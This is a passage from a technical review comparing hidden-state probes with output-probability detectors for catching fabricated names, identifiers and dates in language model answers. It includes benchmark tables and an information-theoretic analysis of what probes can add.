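| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

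All four gains are positive, and none of the intervals includes zero. But the probe's score on its own is a poor guide to the size of the gain. Hidden states alone do much better on recall than on multiple choice, yet adding them to the output features helps far less on recall. A reader who saw only the 0.94 for Qwen could not tell that the improvement over the output-side detector was 0.0016.

On multiple choice, nearly all of the baseline's performance comes from the block of probabilities and samples. That block alone scores 0.8256 for Qwen, while no other block scores above 0.58. It does slightly better than the full baseline because the weak blocks add noise. Adding everything else to this block, including hidden states, raises the score by 0.023.

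These figures also suggest that hidden states repeat much of what the probabilities and samples already reveal. The probability block has an AUC of 0.826 and the hidden states 0.829. If their errors were independent and both had bell-shaped scores of equal spread, combining them would give an AUC of about 0.91, but the actual figure is 0.85.

### How the baseline changes the gain

The multiple-choice baseline originally included the text of the chosen option but not the model's full response. This omission made little difference for Qwen, which typically replied with a single letter, but Llama's median response was 886 characters long. When the researchers added the full response, Llama's baseline rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689, while the combined detector barely moved, from 0.8061 to 0.8075. The gain from adding hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387, so counting words in Llama's explanation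 accounted for about a third of the original gain. A stronger text classifier might account for more of it, but the researchers didn't try one.

They also removed the probabilities and samples from both detectors:

| Model and task | Output side, with / without | Both, with / without | Gain, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 / 0.9853 | 0.9905 / 0.9891 | 0.0016 / 0.0038 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 / 0.9668 | 0.9752 / 0.9725 | 0.0040 / 0.0057 |
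| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 / 0.5684 | 0.8487 / 0.8251 | 0.0289 / 0.2567 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 / 0.5595 | 0.8061 / 0.7816 | 0.0596 / 0.2221 |

The gain on multiple choice rises to more than 0.2, but the detector that produces it is worse than before. A large conditional gain can therefore mean that hidden states are informative or that the baseline is poor. Li, Ma and Wang recommend reporting the gain alongside the baseline, the probe alone and the combination.

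### Why recall leaves so little room

The gain on recall is small because there is little left to gain once you know which identifier the model wrote, a less interesting explanation than redundancy. For Qwen, the identity block alone reaches an AUC of 0.9826, compared with 0.9286 for the full text of the response and 0.8023 for probabilities and samples.

This is because the same invented identifiers recur. Qwen's 693 erroneous responses involve only 238 different ones. The splits separate prompts but not identifiers, so a false identifier in the test data has often appeared in the training data with the label "error", and a classifier can memorise it. A detector also seems unnecessary here, since anyone with the catalogues can look the identifier up.

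Hidden states alone score 0.14 higher on this task than probabilities and samples. That is a large lead for the narrower question of what they add to token probabilities and entropy, and it is close to their lead on long answers. But the hidden state at an identifier token also encodes which identifier it is, so the probe may be memorising the same list. Neither the tiny gain over the full baseline nor the large lead over the probabilities is much evidence of how well the classifier would detect an invented identifier it has never seen.

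The researchers tried to test this directly by keeping each identifier on only one side of the split. They couldn't, because linking responses that shared an identifier put 99.2% of the data into a single group.

They then tried two looser versions. In one, each invented identifier stayed within one group of test data, while real identifiers could appear in both training and test sets. The gain rose from 0.0016 to 0.0142, but the combined detector no longer reliably beat the identity block. This version used the error labels to form the groups, which could bias the result in either direction.

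In the other, they divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, counting only errors and hidden states from that set. The baseline fell from 0.989 to 0.809, and the gain rose to 0.0285 (0.0142 to 0.0434), about the same as Qwen's gain on multiple choice. The task changed slightly, so the two recall figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests that the earlier gain of 0.0016 reflects the repeated identifiers more than any general limit on what hidden states can add.

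### Gains as a share of the remaining distance

A baseline of 0.9889 leaves only 0.0111 for anything to add. One way to allow for this is to divide each gain by the distance between the baseline and 1.0. Li, Ma and Wang don't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures:

| Model and task | Distance to 1.0 | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.0111 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.0288 | 0.0040 | 14% |
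| Qwen, recall, tested one identifier set at a time | 0.1906 | 0.0285 | 15% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.1802 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response included | 0.2311 | 0.0387 | 17% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.2535 | 0.0596 | 24% |

Subtracting a detector's AUROC from 1.0 gives the share of pairs, each with one error and one correct item, that the detector puts in the wrong order. Adding hidden states corrects about one in seven of the baseline's misordered pairs on recall, and between one in six and one in four on multiple choice. Measured this way, most of the difference between the tasks disappears.

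The shares deserve some caution. AUC distances are not strictly comparable, because the last few misordered pairs near 1.0 may be much harder to fix, or may come from wrong labels. The recall shares are also imprecise. With the baseline held fixed, the interval for Qwen's gain corresponds to a share anywhere from 5% to 25%. Users also care about how many errors are caught, and closing a seventh of a tiny gap catches almost no additional errors.

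### Better probes and numerical faults

The probe may have been too weak to show a larger gain. For recall, it averages over every identifier in a response, which could dilute the signal from one invented identifier among four. The researchers tried several alternatives on Qwen, including a small neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. XGBoost raised the score of the hidden states alone from 0.9438 to 0.9586, but it raised the gain from adding them to the output features only from 0.0016 to 0.0021.

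Another approach, which avoided averaging, turned each identifier into a short statement that it exists in the catalogue, ran Qwen on each statement, and kept the highest score for each response. Hidden states alone reached 0.9780, and the gain was 0.0043, the largest on this task. However, about 94% of the test statements also appeared word for word in the training data.

On multiple choice, the alternatives did worse than the original linear probe. The neural network's gain was only 0.0045, with an interval that included zero, so a badly chosen probe can hide most of the gain. None of these tests covered other layers or probes trained to find one bad token within a span.

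Some of the log-probabilities in Qwen's recall data were not finite numbers, and the software dropped them from almost every record. After the researchers rebuilt the features, the gain was 0.0028 on recall and 0.0273 on multiple choice, so the broad result held. But the fault ruined a planned analysis of whether hidden states help more when the model is confident. Nobody has checked Llama's features for the same problem, and the researchers treat the Llama results as exploratory.

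### Gains on other short-answer tasks

An earlier study found gains of a similar size on general questions. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained one detector on probability and entropy features and another on those features plus hidden states. On MMLU, hidden states raised the AUC by 0.057 for Gemma-7B, 0.037 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.021 for LLaMA2-7B. On TriviaQA, the gains were 0.016 for Gemma and 0.013 for LLaMA3.

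LLaMA2 was the exception on TriviaQA, with a gain of 0.086, from 0.811 to 0.897. But when Gemma processed LLaMA2's answers, a detector built on Gemma's features scored higher, at 0.925. Part of LLaMA2's gain may therefore come from information visible in the text that the probability baseline left out.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of features on seven sets of short questions, using the same type of linear probe for each. Combining hidden-state features with output probabilities reliably improved detection, but adding hidden states from more layers did not always help. This supports the view that hidden states and output probabilities overlap but are not interchangeable.

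Hidden states have a much larger advantage when the target is the model's own behaviour. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was correct. Log-probability, stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness together predicted that verdict with an AUC of 0.908, while a linear probe at the line break after the answer reached 0.986. Among wrong answers only, the figures were 0.715 and 0.958. So the hidden states contained considerable information about the coming verdict that was missing from the model's stated confidence. However, Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers, so predicting its verdict is not the same as detecting its errors.

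### Fabricated spans in long text

No published study appears to add hidden states to a full output-side baseline and test the result on fabricated names, dates or citations in long answers. The identifier task is a poor substitute because an invented court case is much less likely than an identifier to recur in another answer. Memorising a list should therefore help less, and the output-side detector will probably start well below 0.98, which leaves more room for hidden states to improve it. But a long answer also gives a text classifier more evidence, and Llama's gain was a third smaller when its responses were longer.

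Srey and colleagues tested long text, using claims from answers about people, cities, films and other subjects. Probes trained on short questions and untrained uncertainty scores did about equally well overall, though which did better varied by model and subject. But they evaluated each method separately and did not measure what one added to the other.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* comes closest to testing what hidden states add to everything the output offers. It uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which models write from a supplied source and any departure from that source counts as an error. The baseline has 33 features for each word, including overlap with the source, a separate model's prediction of whether the source supports the sentence, and probabilities from TinyLlama, a small model run on the finished text. A recurrent network scores each word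 using the words on both sides. Adding the hidden states of the model that wrote the text lowered the AUC from 0.770 to 0.748 for LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.833 to 0.793 for Mistral-7B.

The hidden states were unusually weak in this experiment. Linear probes scored only 0.543 and 0.574, barely better than guessing, and trying all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 one at a time did not help. The network also had to learn from 16,384 hidden-state values alongside the 33 features. Comparing the text with its source is a direct way to find this kind of error, but there is no source to compare with when a model writes from memory.

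Biographies written from memory are closer to the cases that matter here. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) tested a detector of false claims in biographies written by Mistral-7B. The detector used attention weights and the most probable tokens at each position, and it scored 64.2 out of 100 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which rewards catching errors without many false alarms. Its score fell to 58.9 when hidden states were added. Reading attention weights already requires white-box access, so this result doesn't show what hidden states add to output-side information alone.

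Both drops suggest a training problem more than a lack of information, because a classifier could in principle have ignored the extra inputs. In the biography experiment, detectors that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that used attention could train for ten passes without overfitting. Stacking reduces this risk because the final classifier receives one hidden-state score instead of thousands of raw values.

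## Whether anything in a hidden state can be missing from the output

A model computes its hidden states from the text and its logits from the final hidden state. In the strict sense of information theory, a probe therefore can't find any information about an error in the hidden states that isn't already in the text and the full set of logits. But hidden states can hold that information in a form that a simple classifier can use, and how much this helps depends on the classifier and how much of the output it receives.

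### Recovering the final hidden state from the logits

The last step before the softmax is a matrix multiplication:

z = Wh

Here h is the final hidden state after normalisation, z is the list of logits, and W is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, h has 768 numbers and z has 50,257. That makes 50,257 equations for 768 unknowns, so anyone who has W and z can normally solve for h:

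h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

The solution is unique if W has full column rank, which means that any change in h changes at least one logit. Substituting it into the formula for a linear probe gives:

w·h + b = u·z + b, where u = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w

So every linear probe on the final hidden state has an equivalent linear classifier on the full logits that gives identical scores. Training on labelled logits could find the classifier's weights, u, without using W. But it would have to fit 50,257 weights instead of 768, so it would probably need more data.

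Probabilities are almost as good as logits for recovering h. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the constant. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this to recover h up to a linear transformation, which makes no difference to what a linear probe can separate. For a hidden state of d numbers, they need d + 1 log-probabilities, provided that the rows of W for those tokens are different enough. Some rows were nearly redundant, so they used about 100 extra tokens and chose the whole set at random. From a series of these recovered vectors, they reconstructed 51% of hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method based on log-probabilities.

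The same relation lets outsiders estimate the size of h, because logits from different prompts all lie in a space with only as many dimensions as h. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) uses this method and estimates that the hidden states of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo have about 4,096 numbers.

In some models, the unembedding matrix has only approximately full column rank. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) counts the dimensions that the logits occupy. The count almost exactly matches the hidden-state size of 2,048 for Pythia 1.4B, but is 757 for a model whose hidden states have 768 numbers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports a similar shortfall in GPT-2, where about a dozen directions in h have almost no effect on the logits. A group of neurons that regulate the model's confidence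 write almost exclusively to those directions. They can still influence the output because normalisation rescales the whole vector, so a large component in these directions shrinks the rest and flattens the probabilities. A probe could read that component directly, whereas the logits reflect only its effect on their overall scale. This exception is small but relevant to detecting uncertain claims.

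The final normalisation also removes the hidden state's original length. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes this step as placing all hidden states on a sphere. A probe that reads the vector before normalisation can still use its length.

None of this applies to earlier layers. Most probes take their input from those layers, including the probes of Li, Ma and Wang and of Obeso and colleagues.

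### Hidden states as a function of the text

A second argument covers every layer. With fixed weights, the same text always produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding. Shannon's mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, with no limit on the computation needed to get from one to the other. Processing X can never increase it. If Y is the label "fabricated" or "correct", then:

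I(h; Y) ≤ I(text; Y) and I(h; Y | text) = 0

The second formula means that someone who already has the text, and unlimited computation, learns nothing more about the label from the hidden state.

Conversely, the hidden state almost always identifies the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last tokens. They treat the distance between the two hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two texts different hidden states, then show that gradient descent can't move randomly initialised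 weights into the zero-probability set. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, although heavy rounding or two tokens with identical vectors could create some.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to output distributions. If the extension is correct, the text, the hidden state and the full next-token distribution all contain the same Shannon information about whether a date is false.

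This conclusion is correct but doesn't help much in choosing a detector. A reader with an encyclopedia can find the error in "She won her second Nobel Prize in 1912", but a classifier that counts words can't find it from the same text. Shannon's measure also takes the model's weights as known constants, so it doesn't count applying the facts stored in them to the sentence as adding information. Hewitt and colleagues give the extreme case of a code that assigns each sentence its own arbitrary integer. Such a code has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as a language model's hidden states do.

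### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one who may choose only from a given class of classifiers, V. For linear probes, V would contain every possible setting of w and b. Each classifier f turns an input x into a probability for each label, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gives to the true label y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any member of the class can reach:

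H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for classifiers that receive no input. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is a smaller class, processing can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the decrypted message, since unlimited computation could break the code. But a reader with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing from it until it is decrypted.

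Nazir and colleagues report a milder case, where both methods used only one generation step. The earlier method passed the raw list of probabilities to the network that reconstructs the prompt, while theirs passed the compressed vector. The two inputs are equivalent in theory, but using the vector raised exact recovery from 17% to 24% on Llama 2 Chat. On the base version of Llama 2, exact recovery stayed at about 27%.

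To measure what hidden states add to a baseline B, Hewitt and colleagues extend the definition to two inputs:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Conditional probing estimates this by comparing the average penalties of its two classifiers on new data. In an invented example, 20% of the names in a set of answers are fabricated. A classifier with no input can do no better than predict a 20% chance of fabrication for every name, which gives an average penalty of 0.50 nats. Token probabilities reduce the penalty to 0.40, hidden states alone to 0.36, and both together to 0.34. The hidden states therefore contain 0.14 nats of usable information (0.50 − 0.36), which is 0.04 more than the token probabilities contain. Their conditional contribution is 0.06 nats (0.40 − 0.34), the reduction from adding them to the token probabilities.

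The same distinction appears in Hewitt and colleagues' measurements on ELMo, an older language model with two context-sensitive layers. The first layer revealed 0.20 bits more about a word's part of speech than the word itself did, and the second layer revealed 0.16 bits more, which suggests that information fades with depth. The conditional figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of what the second layer seemed to have lost was already available from the word.

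The conditional gain that Li, Ma and Wang measured applies the same idea to AUC. It therefore depends on both the class of classifier and the baseline, and the question of how much hidden states add has no single answer until someone specifies both. If the baseline included the text and every function were allowed, the gain would be exactly zero. With linear classifiers the gain can be large, but a better text classifier can shrink it. For example, counting the words in Llama's explanations removed a third of the gain.

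A small class can also miss information that is there. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation may contain a lot of information about a label but encode it so non-linearly that little of it is usable. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain nothing relevant.

In practice, hidden states could have an advantage over the usual output scores for four reasons:

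- Entropy and perplexity each reduce thousands of logits to one number.
- Interfaces that return probabilities typically give only those of the top few tokens.
- Earlier layers may hold information in a form that later layers make harder to read.
- The model computes a token's probability before it chooses the token, but a probe usually reads the hidden state afterwards.

### Different hidden states with the same entropy

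A toy model shows how much information a single number can leave out. Each hidden state has two numbers, the vocabulary has four tokens (A, B, C and D), and the rows of W are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

| Hidden state | Logits for A, B, C, D | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0.78, 0.10, 0.01, 0.10 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0.10, 0.78, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.73 |
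| (1, 0.5) | 2, 1, −2, −1 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.77 |
| (1, −0.5) | 2, −1, −2, 1 | 0.70, 0.03, 0.01, 0.26 | 0.77 |

Suppose the hidden state (1, 0) leads to an error and (0, 1) to a correct token. Both give an entropy of 0.73 and a top probability of 0.78, so they can't be distinguished by entropy or by the perplexity of the most probable token. A linear probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 gives them scores of 1 and −1. The full logits work equally well, because the formula for u gives (0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25), and the dot products of u with the two logit vectors are also 1 and −1.

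The text would also reveal the difference in this pair, because the model most likely writes A in one case and B in the other. The last two rows are harder to tell apart. A is the most probable token in both, with the same probability and the same entropy, and only the second most probable token differs. A probe can separate the rows by reading the second number in the hidden state, but so can anyone who knows whether that token is B or D.

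In this example, the hidden state is more informative than entropy but no more informative than the probabilities paired with their tokens. A classifier trained on the full distribution could find the same pattern without access to the model's internals. We can't conclude from this example whether real errors differ in this way, only that a probe can outperform entropy even when the logits contain the same information.

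Recovering the toy model's hidden state takes only two or three log-probabilities, but recovering Qwen2.5-7B's would take 3,585 at every position. An interface that returned 20 would give 19 equations for 3,584 unknowns, although those 20 might still contain most of the information useful for detecting errors. Nazir and colleagues describe a way to get more log-probabilities from interfaces that let users raise a chosen token's score. The user searches for the smallest increase that makes the model pick the token, which reveals its log-probability. This takes several requests per token, so recovering one hidden state would take thousands, far too many for checking an answer as the model writes it.

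### Probe accuracy by layer

If the final layers make information harder to read, a probe should do best on an earlier layer. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate detector on each layer and tested it on WebQuestions, a set of questions about named people, places and things. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28, then gradually declined. For LLaMA-2-7B, it peaked much earlier, around layer 14 of 32.

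Their explanation is that the last layers discard confidence signals the model doesn't need to predict the next token. If Nikolaou and colleagues are right that the final hidden state still identifies the whole text, "discard" is too strong, and it would be more accurate to say that the signals become harder for a small detector to extract.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found a similar pattern in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the three natural-text benchmarks, linear probes did best between layers 13 and 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral, and at layer 19 or 20 of 28 for Qwen. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUC by at most 0.01, which suggests that the signal at those layers is close to linear. Each dataset had only 400 items, about 80 of them for testing, so the exact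 position of the peak is partly noise.

The drop after the peak was small. If most of the usable signal remains at the final layer, then by the argument from z = Wh, a linear classifier on the full logits at that position could use most of it too. So on tasks like these, reading from an earlier layer may account for only a modest part of a probe's advantage.

Aiersilan's probes had AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while methods based on repeated samples stayed below 0.55, but Aiersilan acknowledges that this gap comes from the design of the test. The benchmark supplied both the right and the wrong answers, and the sampling methods never received the answer being judged. They measured how much the model's own answers to the question varied, so their score for a question was the same whichever answer was being judged.

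Choosing the right layer also doesn't help if no layer has a usable signal. In the experiment described earlier on departures from a source text, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.64, even for a recurrent network that read the hidden states in sequence. Learned combinations of all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 did not recover a useful signal either.

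### Entropy at every layer

Entropy can also be computed at earlier layers. A technique called the logit lens applies the final normalisation and W to an earlier layer's hidden state, then turns the result into probabilities with the softmax. This gives the distribution the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (2024) uses these distributions to measure, layer by layer, how much a supplied context reduces the model's uncertainty about a question. The method needs no training on labelled answers.

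Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, record three entropies per layer: one for the hidden state, one for the attention update and one for the feed-forward update. For Qwen2.5-7B this produces 84 numbers, compared with 3,584 in a single hidden state. A classifier then learns which patterns across the layers indicate an error. The AUCs on TriviaQA were:

| Detector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
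|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Output entropy, averaged over tokens | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Neural-network probe on hidden states | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Hidden-state entropy at every layer, linear | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| All three entropies at every layer, linear | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| All three entropies, small neural network | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

How uncertainty changes across the layers is clearly more informative than its final value. For two of the three models, it is also more informative than the hidden states are to an ordinary probe, even though these entropies are all computed from the model's internal vectors. Processing has created usable information here, because the softmax and the entropy formula perform computations that the probe would otherwise have had to learn.

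The results for a single layer are less impressive. In *TriLens*, hidden-state entropy at the best layer for each model and dataset has an AUC between 0.63 and 0.86. That is higher than the AUC of averaged output entropy in 10 of 12 cases, but the best layer was picked from 28 to 42 layers after the results were known. The best layer also varied a lot, from early or middle layers on some tasks that gave the model a passage to read to layers close to the end on TriviaQA.

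These results still don't show that the output lacks the information. The output scores in the table are fixed formulas, while the layer entropies feed a classifier trained on thousands of examples. Yang and colleagues did not train a comparable classifier on the final distribution. They also ran the model over prepared sequences. They explain the method's success by suggesting that feed-forward layers retrieve the right answer while the preceding text commits the model to a wrong one. That explanation may fit errors already present in the supplied text better than cases where the model generates a false name itself.

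### Before and after the token

In the Curie example, the model strongly favours the false "12" over the true "11". The entropy is the same whichever it writes, because the model computes the probabilities before choosing a token. The chosen token's probability does change with the choice, but it is misleading here because it is higher for the false date. The hidden state at the chosen token depends on both that token and the earlier text, so it can differ between a true date and a false one.

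The distribution for the token after "12" can also differ. Once "12" is in the text, the model computes this distribution from the final hidden state at "12". The usual scores for a span omit it because they stop at the distribution from which the model drew the span's last token. A detector with access to full logits could wait one step and include it. Probes therefore have a timing advantage over the standard scores, but not over every score that could be computed from the logits.

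Bhatnagar and colleagues compared detectors that used only the hidden states of the question with detectors that also used those of the answer, which gives an idea of how much the later reading helps. Adding the answer's hidden states raised the AUC by between 0.01 and 0.07 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions where the model writes out its reasoning, the AUC rose by 0.049 as the share of the answer available to the detector increased from 5% to 100%.

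The detectors that used only the question were fairly good, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.87. Since there was no answer yet, they must have been predicting which questions the model tends to get wrong. That is useful for trivia, but less so for a long answer in which the same prompt leads to both true and false names.

Researchers have not settled which token position works best. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests the last tokens of both the prompt and the answer because earlier studies disagree. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites evidence that the signal is strongest at the tokens that state the answer, which may come well before the response ends. It therefore uses the last token of the first sentence, since models often give their answer in that sentence. A span-level probe avoids much of this problem because it reads the name or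 date itself.

### Semantic entropy from one hidden state

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues tested whether hidden states encode semantic entropy, a kind of uncertainty that a single token's probability doesn't capture. They trained probes to tell high semantic entropy from low. On short answers from models such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the probes reached AUCs of 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers. They did only slightly worse when they read the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

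A probe could score well on the BioASQ dataset just by recognising the type of question. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so they have few possible meanings and tend to have low semantic entropy.

A second test gave better evidence that the probes were tracking uncertainty. The researchers took trivia questions and added a passage containing the answer. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

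The probes were less successful at detecting wrong answers, which is the task that matters here. On types of question absent from their training data, they did better than probes trained on correctness, with average AUC gains of 0.02 to 0.11, but they did not match semantic entropy computed from ten actual samples. Anyone who can run the model several times can compute semantic entropy from its text alone, so the probes used the hidden state to approximate, with less compute, information that is also available from the output.

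## Training or access: detectors that learn from output probabilities

If the output contains much of the same information as the hidden states, a classifier trained on the output should close part of the gap between entropy and a probe. Most comparisons can't show how much, because the probe has two advantages over entropy, access to hidden states and training on labelled answers. Obeso and colleagues found that probes beat entropy on long answers, but that lead could come mostly from access to the model's internals, which outside users can't get, or mostly from the labels, which anyone can pay for.

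### Labels and access in a two-by-two table

Perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy use only the output and need no labels. A few hidden-state scores don't need labels either. INSIDE samples several answers and measures how much their hidden states vary, and HalluShift measures the cosine distance between a response's hidden states at two layers. SAPLMA, a linear probe from 2023, and the probes of Obeso and colleagues learn from labelled examples. SAPLMA uses the hidden state at the answer's last token.

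The remaining combination is a detector that is trained on labels but uses only the model's output. Li, Ma and Wang's output-side detector is one example. Two others are LOS-Net, which takes whole token distributions as input, and a much simpler classifier that uses a few statistics of the log-probabilities.

| | No labels | Trained on labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | Perplexity, token entropy, semantic entropy | Li, Ma and Wang's detector, LOS-Net, log-probability statistics |
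| Hidden states | INSIDE, HalluShift | SAPLMA, the probes of Obeso and colleagues |

Kossen and colleagues' probes fall between the two columns, because they train on semantic entropy and not on whether answers are correct.

With a trained output detector in hand, a probe's lead over entropy splits into two parts:

probe − entropy = (trained output detector − entropy) + (probe − trained output detector)

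The first bracket is the gain from training, and the second is the gain from access to hidden states. This split is fair only if both trained detectors had the same labels and similarly capable classifiers, and few comparisons meet that condition.

### Learning from whole token distributions

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, built LOS-Net to judge whether an answer is correct from next-token probabilities alone. It is a small transformer with about a million parameters. Its input starts as a table with one row for each token in the answer and one column for each token in the vocabulary. LOS-Net then works as follows:

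1. It sorts each row from the highest probability to the lowest and keeps the top 1,000. Rows from models with different vocabularies then have the same format.
2. It adds the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, because after sorting nothing marks which entry that was.
3. It adds that token's rank, meaning the number of tokens that had a higher probability.
4. It compresses each row with a learned matrix, attaches the probability and rank information, and passes the sequence through the transformer, so that it can weigh each position in the light of the others.
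5. It turns the result into one score for the whole answer. Training uses binary cross-entropy on answers labelled correct or wrong.

In the Curie example, the sorted row for the year starts with 0.95 and 0.05. If the model writes "12", the added probability is 0.95 and the rank is 0. If it writes "11", they are 0.05 and 1.

The rest of the row matters because the written token's probability doesn't show how the remaining probability is distributed. In an example from Bar-Shalom and colleagues, the written token has probability 0.5, and the other half may all belong to one rival or be spread thinly over many tokens. A score that uses only the written token's probability is the same in both cases. Token entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and about 2.65 if the other half is spread evenly over 50 tokens. But they didn't include token entropy among their baselines, so their results don't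 show how much LOS-Net gains over a classifier that receives the entropy at each position.

LOS-Net can also provably approximate a broad family of simpler scores. Each score is computed by giving every token a value, dropping the tokens that miss a confidence threshold, and adding up the remaining values. The mean, minimum and maximum token probability all have this form. So if LOS-Net does worse than one of them, the cause must be its training rather than a limit on what it can compute.

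### LOS-Net against simple scores and probes

The tests use three datasets. HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, Movies has questions about which actor played a given role, and IMDB has film reviews to classify by sentiment. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained LOS-Net on 10,000 labelled answers for each combination of model and dataset. They also trained versions that used only the probability and rank of each written token. In the AUCs below, "best simple score" is the best of six scores: the mean, minimum and maximum of the probabilities, and the same three for the logits.

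| Model and dataset | Best simple score | Semantic entropy | Trained on written tokens | LOS-Net | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B, Movies | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, Movies | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
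| Llama-3-8B, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

LOS-Net beats every other output method in all six rows. It also beats the probe on IMDB, by a wide margin for Llama. It roughly ties with the probe in the other rows, except on HotpotQA for Llama, where it scores 0.04 lower.

IMDB is a weak test of fabrication because the model only has to label a review it is given. Averaged over the other four rows, the best simple score has an AUC of 0.68, a detector trained on the written tokens reaches 0.70, LOS-Net reaches 0.74, and the probe reaches 0.75. So on these short factual answers, someone with labels but no access to hidden states can get most of the probe's improvement over the best simple score, provided that the interface returns more than the written token's probability.

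Using only the ten highest probabilities at each position, LOS-Net scored 0.718 on HotpotQA for Mistral, compared with 0.729 using the highest 1,000. The top ten already held 99.5% of the total probability. Detecting these errors apparently takes only a handful of log-probabilities per token, whereas reconstructing a hidden state would take thousands.

The extended version of the paper, *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (2025), adds Qwen2.5-7B. On Movies, LOS-Net reached 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the detectors trained on written tokens. This was the largest gain from the full distribution on any of the factual datasets; the gain on HotpotQA was only 0.02. The paper reports no probe for Qwen, so it is unclear whether hidden states would have added anything.

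Sorting removes the identity of every token, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge, so LOS-Net can't detect whether the runner-up to "12" was another year or a comma. In the toy model with four tokens, it would receive the same input from the two hidden states that differed only in their second most probable token. A detector that kept the token identities might do better.

### Where the probe reads

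This comparison did not use a strong probe. In at least five of the six rows, the probe's figures match those that *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reported for a probe that reads the end of the answer. The paper also reported that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer itself, such as the name in the invented reply "The role went to Gary Oldman, who had just turned forty". Probes that read these tokens scored higher than probes that read the end, so the near-tie with LOS-Net understates what hidden states can offer.

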